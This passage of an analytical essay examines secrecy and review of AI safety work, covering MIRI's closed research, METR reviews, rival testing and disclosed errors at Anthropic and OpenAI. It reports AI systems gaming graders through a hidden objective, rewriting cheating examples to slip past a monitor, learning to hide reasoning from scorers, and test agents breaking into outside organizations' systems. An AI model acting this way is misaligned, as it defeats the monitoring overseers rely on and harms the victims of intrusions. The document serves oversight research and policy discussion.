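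Shlegeris tried to estimate how much outsiders miss. He thought the private information he would get as an employee of a leading AI developer would help him make AI go well about as much as seeing, 2.5 months early, everything he would otherwise learn about AI. He called this a guess and wished someone would do a proper survey, though the company staff he asked had given a similar median.

The estimate leaves out other advantages of working at a developer, such as early use of the newest models. It also applies to an unusually well-connected outsider. Shlegeris's friends at the companies tell him what their employers would allow them to share, and other researchers occasionally leak to him. Someone without such friends in a distant city would probably be further behind. Similarly, in de Rassenfosse and colleagues' study, it was distant inventors who stopped building on the patents behind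 secret inventions.

The secrets also vary in value, which a single average doesn't show. Shlegeris thinks employees' most valuable private knowledge concerns how companies train models to behave well and what goes wrong when they try. Some insiders told him this knowledge had moderately changed their views on the risk of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, while others said it had made little difference. He thinks technical tricks matter less, because few are relevant to safety and models with publicly available weights already show much about how training works. One exception was the Chinchilla scaling laws, which are useful for predicting AI progress. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew them before DeepMind published them. If each company worked them out independently, they duplicated effort, as GCHQ and Stanford did on encryption.

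Compartmentalization also hides part of a company from its own employees, though Shlegeris thinks a technical employee's knowledge is still closer to the chief executive's than to that of an outsider like him. Employees know little about other companies beyond rumor. Shlegeris heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals already knew its method for training models to reason.

Shlegeris expects the outsiders' disadvantage to shrink for a while as competition forces companies to release models quickly. It could then grow sharply if one company got far enough ahead to keep its best models for its own research. Two months of missing information would also matter more if AI were advancing faster, since an outsider's work could be obsolete before it was finished.

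Companies may also lose staff because of their publication rules. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) reports that DeepMind's record of attracting and keeping researchers worsened around the time it tightened its rules. Zeki, the data firm that did the analysis, suggested that the rules may have weakened one of the company's main attractions. But 25 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, and 14 percent went to OpenAI. Both companies also have secrecy rules, so most of those people probably did not leave for the freedom to publish.

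### Closed research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The longest test of closed safety research took place not at a big developer but at a small nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it about 25 years ago to study how to make advanced AI act according to human values. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* that most of its research would become "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

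The policy covered projects that MIRI had begun in 2017. Its researchers hoped to replace gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that produces today's models, with something whose workings people could understand from the start.

Soares worried that such research might also help people build powerful AI before anyone could make it safe, and he thought nobody could tell in advance whether it would. He thought a safety discovery like interval arithmetic, which tracks the error in a calculation without speeding it up, would be harmless to publish. But probability theory, which can't classify a photograph by itself, was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. If MIRI found something like probability theory, publishing it might do harm years later.

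Soares also argued that secrecy would help people think. Researchers at MIRI had been shying away from ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew that nothing would leave the room. Under the new policy, they could tell a colleague about an idea first and decide later whether outsiders should hear it. Soares therefore wanted secrecy from outsiders partly so that researchers could think and talk freely among themselves, which was also the bargain at Los Alamos. He had more practical reasons too. Explaining half-formed ideas took time, and he doubted that they would be much use to anyone else yet.

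He expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to hire, raise money, collaborate and get useful criticism from visitors, and others might waste time rediscovering its results. He still thought the research would go faster overall.

At the end of 2019 MIRI reported that the project was making steady progress but that its concrete results were disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. He did not list secrecy as a possible cause, although outside critics might have spotted a flaw in the theory sooner.

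One failure is very weak evidence about the effect of secrecy when the goal is this ambitious. Suppose the project would have had a 10 percent chance of success if run openly, and that secrecy, if it is harmful, cuts the chance to 5 percent. The project would then fail 95 percent of the time if secrecy is harmful and 90 percent of the time if it isn't. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should raise the probability of harm only to about 51 percent after seeing the project fail.

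MIRI's other work in the same years included several published theoretical results, among them a new way of describing an agent and its surroundings. These don't provide a comparison, because MIRI chose which work to make public and warned that it was not typical of its research as a whole. MIRI does not seem to have run short of money, since it reported more than $6 million in support in 2020 against spending of slightly over $7.4 million.

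Contact among MIRI's researchers may have mattered more than contact with outsiders. During the pandemic many of them moved into shared houses in rural areas, where they found that they got feedback sooner and changed course faster and more often, which they credited to closer daily conversation. The biggest change was giving up the 2017 projects, a failure MIRI recognized by itself in about three years. The researchers may have overestimated how much the new arrangement helped, since it was new and many of them enjoyed it.

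Reports about morale conflict. Soares's researchers said that confidentiality freed them to think. One commenter later wrote online that a few people had described MIRI's confidentiality norms as harmful to them, and that some had reportedly found the norms close to paralyzing. This single secondhand report gives little idea of how common the feeling was. Confusion about the rules may have contributed, since people who aren't sure what they may say, or whose permission they need, tend to say nothing. Soares conceded that the terms of one later team's agreement may not have gotten through to all its members, though he had tried to explain them.

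Secrecy also kept outsiders from learning from MIRI's mistakes. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried, what failed or why. MIRI announced that its approach had not worked but kept the technical details private, so another group could unknowingly spend years on the same idea.

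## Checking confidential safety work inside AI developers

When a company keeps its safety research to itself, other scientists can't repeat it, so the company has to arrange its own checks. AI developers have asked employees, rivals, nonprofits and their own models to look for mistakes. The value of a check depends on what the reviewers can see, who picks them, what they may publish and what a bad finding can stop. Like JASON, most people who review AI developers have no power to stop a program.

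### Colleagues and planted flaws

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on whether its models might act on their own in ways that lead to catastrophe. It was reviewed by a separate group of employees, the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic (2025) cut some passages from the public version but made them available to both reviewers and to its technical staff. It also asked the reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate. For this document at least, Anthropic was more open with its own staff than OpenAI was in its tents. But the internal reviewers worked for the company they were judging and may have shared its assumptions.

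A company can test its auditors by planting a flaw for them to find. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, exploiting flaws in the automated graders that companies use in training. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model without knowing what to look for. The three teams that could study the model's internals and its training data all found the goal. The fourth could only ask the model questions, much as a customer can, and failed. The result suggests that access matters a great deal, though one team is too few to prove that outsiders can't find such goals.

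Anthropic has also tested its monitoring this way, according to its report on the Mythos Preview model. It gave its training monitor realistic examples of models cheating at their tasks, and the monitor caught about 90 percent of them often enough to rate them as severe. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor reliably caught, allowing it up to 50 attempts and showing it the monitor's reasoning between attempts. About 40 percent of these examples then fell below the threshold for a severe rating. The monitor therefore catches ordinary cheating well but does much worse against a model that can study it, though Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard.

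For its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked one of its own models to look for omissions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Mythos 5 had access to internal messages, documents and code, and finished its review in 24 minutes. The review described one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had left out an informative incident when it could have described it less specifically. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. A model can read more company records than any outside reviewer, and it won't take a job at a competitor. But the report was partly about whether such models can be trusted, so a model's approval should count for little. Its criticisms are more useful because people can check them.

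### Rivals testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested the safety of each other's models. Each company chose its own tests and published its results, and both relaxed some of the outer safeguards on their models for the exercise. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which kept them from making things up but also made them less useful.

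A rival has expertise, its own tests and no reason to be lenient, so the exchange could expose blind spots shared by a company's own researchers. But the companies gave each other access to models already on sale. Neither saw the other's training process or unpublished safety research, and a bad result could at most embarrass a company into changing a released model.

Fear of antitrust law may discourage deeper exchanges. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several possible forms, including joint testing, sharing accident reports and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Regulators could mistake some of these for collusion, since competitors who agree to delay a product are restricting output. Anthropic asked in 2024 for official guidance on what the law permits. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter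 companies even if they would win. That is plausible, but the companies also have commercial reasons to hide their training methods from each other, and clearer law would not remove those.

### METR's reviews of risk reports

METR gets more access than a rival developer does. For the 2025 pilot, it received the unredacted report and the Stress-Testing Team's draft review, and it questioned key employees in writing and in interviews (METR, 2025). METR says both the report and its own review went through several revisions as a result.

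METR had similar access in early 2026, when Anthropic reported on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about the report. METR (2026) judged the report's redactions by their scope, the company's reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing text was material. Readers of the public version can learn whether an independent group thinks the missing evidence matters, although they can't check that evidence themselves.

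METR also criticizes the reports it reviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, included a section on the danger of AI systems automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion may still be right. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review appeared in May, about three months after the report and the release of Opus 4.6, so it came too late to delay the model's release.

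Anthropic arranged these reviews itself. In April 2026, it changed its safety policy to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects part of the company's board, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer (Signal and Syntax, *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review*, 2026). This could make reviewers less dependent on the managers they criticize, but the trust did not request a review of the August report.

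Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic must now disclose its redactions and may split an unredacted review among several reviewers. Splitting limits what any one reviewer could leak, but it also applies need-to-know rules to the review itself. If one reviewer learns that a monitor misses certain behavior and another learns that a model shows that behavior, both may miss the danger. To see it, someone would have to read the whole report, or the reviewers would have to compare notes.

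METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which confidential evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary. A reviewer who sees all four companies can notice when one lacks a safeguard the others have, which no company's own staff could easily do.

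### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI gave outsiders unusual access in the summer of 2026, after agents it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators could and could not examine. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research on a contract with METR.

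The investigators first had two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had given them about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 transcripts. The later visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

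OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. The scope excluded how the behavior had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether the planned repairs would be enough. The investigators could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had blocked access to it even for its own researchers, and they had to ask staff for data instead of searching the company's systems. They could therefore describe what the agents had done much better than they could explain why OpenAI's training had produced a model that would do it.

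OpenAI could also remove any confidential information from the investigators' public report. The private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and the company allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators negotiated a statement at the top of the report that OpenAI cut nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text. They admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own findings the same day. The investigators had not seen those findings in advance and did not vouch for them.

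Even with full access, three people could not have read the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators relied on AI agents for most of the reading and sometimes took a while to notice the agents' errors. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out. Repeating part of the analysis with a rival company's model would be a better check, if OpenAI were willing to let that model read the transcripts.

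The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and study their training data. The August investigators could not do most of this.

### The pledge to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment. In early October the pledges were less than a month old, and it was too early to know how much the evaluators would see or whether they could publish without permission.

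*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a small precedent, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. He found several weaknesses that were new to the company. A permanent evaluator could also follow a project as it develops, instead of reviewing a report months later. But someone who spends years in the same office may come to think like the staff, and may hesitate to publish criticism that could end the arrangement.

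Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that a separate international safety laboratory could struggle to get access to the best models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies that needed them. Embedding evaluators in companies avoids these problems, because the evaluators have access to the models if the company keeps its word and can learn from the company's researchers without hiring them.

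### An error in training and two in safeguards

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed a training error that weakened one of its safety checks. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs that a model is planning something harmful. During training, a program scores the model's attempts, and the model becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. If the program has access to the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score and hides what it is doing. Anthropic had meant to keep the reasoning hidden from the scoring program, but a technical error exposed it in about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

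Anthropic found the error itself, but it admitted that it had discovered more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes new estimates from the company's August report. Training had used exposed reasoning in 0.2 percent of episodes for Opus 4.6, 5.1 percent for Mythos Preview and 2.7 percent for the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The 5.1 percent may be lower than the earlier 8 percent because it counts only episodes that Anthropic trained on. The affected models came out between February and June 2026, so the problem lasted several months.

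The error may have done lasting harm. In one test, a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. For attempts with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about zero in earlier models to 3.8 percent in Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not know at first whether the error had affected the model's reasoning. By August it believed the leak had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, according to thezvi. An outsider would have struggled to find the cause because it lay in the training code.

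Another error lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons were not running on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody could see the problem in the usual records.

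Anthropic later had a model search the raw transcripts. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from exercises testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is more reassuring about the 62 than about the rest. If ten of the 378 had been real misuse disguised as testing, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 43 percent chance of missing all ten.

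Anthropic did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its February report. The company has since raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February from "very low" to "low". METR could not be expected to catch the omission in its spring review, which covered only the section on automated research.

Anthropic found a third problem, in its cybersecurity tests, after OpenAI disclosed a similar one. Models under test had reached the open internet and broken into the systems of three real organizations, with the earliest incidents in April 2026. On July 23, soon after the disclosure, Anthropic stopped the tests and began reviewing old transcripts. A private warning from OpenAI might have had the same effect, but a public one could reach every developer at once.

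Outside testers also brought risks, since these incidents took place in systems run by other organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with weakened cybersecurity safeguards to adopt a set of precautions. The company has also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents.

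A law requiring companies to report accidents would not have revealed these errors any sooner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows what happened. Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing what it found. But its record may look worse than those of rivals that searched less thoroughly or disclosed less, so the disclosed errors can't show which company makes the most mistakes.

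### Whether secrecy leaves too few experts

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that if a company builds its most powerful systems in secret, too few experts will know enough about them to catch its mistakes. The few who do will work for the company and may talk mostly to one another. He wanted companies to tell outsiders much more, so that many more scientists could look for problems.

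Defenders of tight security reply that thieves and rivals would read the same disclosures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American AI companies were protecting their discoveries badly. He argued that if China stole them, the United States would lose a lead that could give it time for safety work. Some safety results are also dual-use. A full account of how a filter recognizes questions about biological weapons would help engineers at other companies, but also people who want to get past it.

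Charnock and colleagues propose a compromise for models that companies use internally. A company would publish summaries of what the models can do and how it uses and controls them. It would give the sensitive details to regulators or to trusted reviewers who agree to keep them confidential, and could publish some of them after a delay. This would address much of the concern about theft. Charnock and colleagues concede that it can't fully protect a company's reputation, because a regulator may dislike what it learns, but they think companies benefit from finding such problems early.

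Kokotajlo could answer that relying on trusted reviewers still leaves the checking to a few people. METR reviewed Anthropic's reports, ran the four-company pilot and led the investigation at OpenAI. If METR's staff have a blind spot, every company they review may end up with the same one. Defenders of security could answer that each additional reviewer is another person who might leak information.

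The known errors suggest that, for some problems, reviewers' access matters more than how many there are. The exposed reasoning and the missing filters were hidden in code and settings, so thousands more people reading Anthropic's published papers would probably not have found them. A few outsiders with more access than the public have found faults. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI let British and American government testers try unreleased versions of their filters, and used the weaknesses the testers found to strengthen the filters.

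Kokotajlo's argument is stronger for mistakes of judgment. After reading the public version of the August report, thezvi objected that Anthropic had listed eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe, then treated ruling those out as ruling out all others. Readers can make that criticism without secret data, and having more of them helps because someone with an unusual background might think of a ninth way. A company can often publish this kind of reasoning without revealing much that a thief could use.

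More readers and more access won't help if the people who decide don't understand what they receive. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that safety documents may no longer show that anyone understands the system, because companies write them in a hurry and increasingly with AI. They suggest that whoever approves a model should have to explain the safety argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and say what they don't understand. They have worked through two examples on paper but have not yet tried these tests on a real decision-maker.

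### How far the wartime comparison holds

AI developers differ from the Manhattan Project in ways that should make secrecy less harmful. A company cannot classify its work and relies mostly on contracts and trade-secret law, so an employee who reports a danger to a regulator risks much less than a weapons scientist who published a bomb design. California's SB-53 protects some employees who report dangers. Researchers also move between rivals and take ideas with them, despite noncompete agreements, whereas Groves could keep Chicago's physicists from talking to those at Los Alamos. A mistaken assumption shared by a whole company may therefore be corrected sooner than it would be in a sealed weapons program. But this movement does little to expose a wrong setting in the training code, because researchers bring general knowledge to a new employer, not copies of the old employer's logs.

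Because confidential work at AI developers is not a state secret, it also lacks a check that classified programs have. In the X-ray laser dispute, Congress could send in GAO's auditors. When members of Congress asked Anthropic about its cybersecurity tests in August 2026, the company replied by letter. Rep. Casar's office then listed questions that it said the company had failed to answer fully, including whether the three incidents were the only ones.

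Profit gives companies another reason to stay silent. A bad result can drive away customers and investors, and a release date may depend on a good one. Classified programs faced financial pressure too. Livermore wanted money for its laser, and the A-12's contractors had reasons to hide their rising costs. The A-12 may be a better comparison for AI developers than Los Alamos, because its managers were also judging work on which their own companies' money depended. Commercial pressure makes it more important that someone other than the developer chooses the reviewer.

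Safety results also differ from weapon designs in who benefits when they spread. The United States was worse off if the Soviet Union learned how implosion worked, but the public is safer when a rival developer learns how to keep a model from deceiving its testers. The company that made the discovery may be safer too, since an accident at one developer could bring regulation or harm to all of them. The wartime case for secrecy is therefore much weaker for results that mainly prevent accidents, though it still has some force for dual-use results and for anything that would help a thief.

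These differences affect how much secrecy a company needs, but not what a person can work out from partial information. An engineer who knows that scoring code must not have access to a model's reasoning, but doesn't know why, could misapply the rule when building a new training task, as the Army misapplied the uranium limit at Oak Ridge. Reviewers still need the underlying data early enough to affect a decision, which the A-12's cost analyst did not get. A company that embeds an evaluator could give that person access before training ends and name in advance who must respond to a warning before the model can be used.
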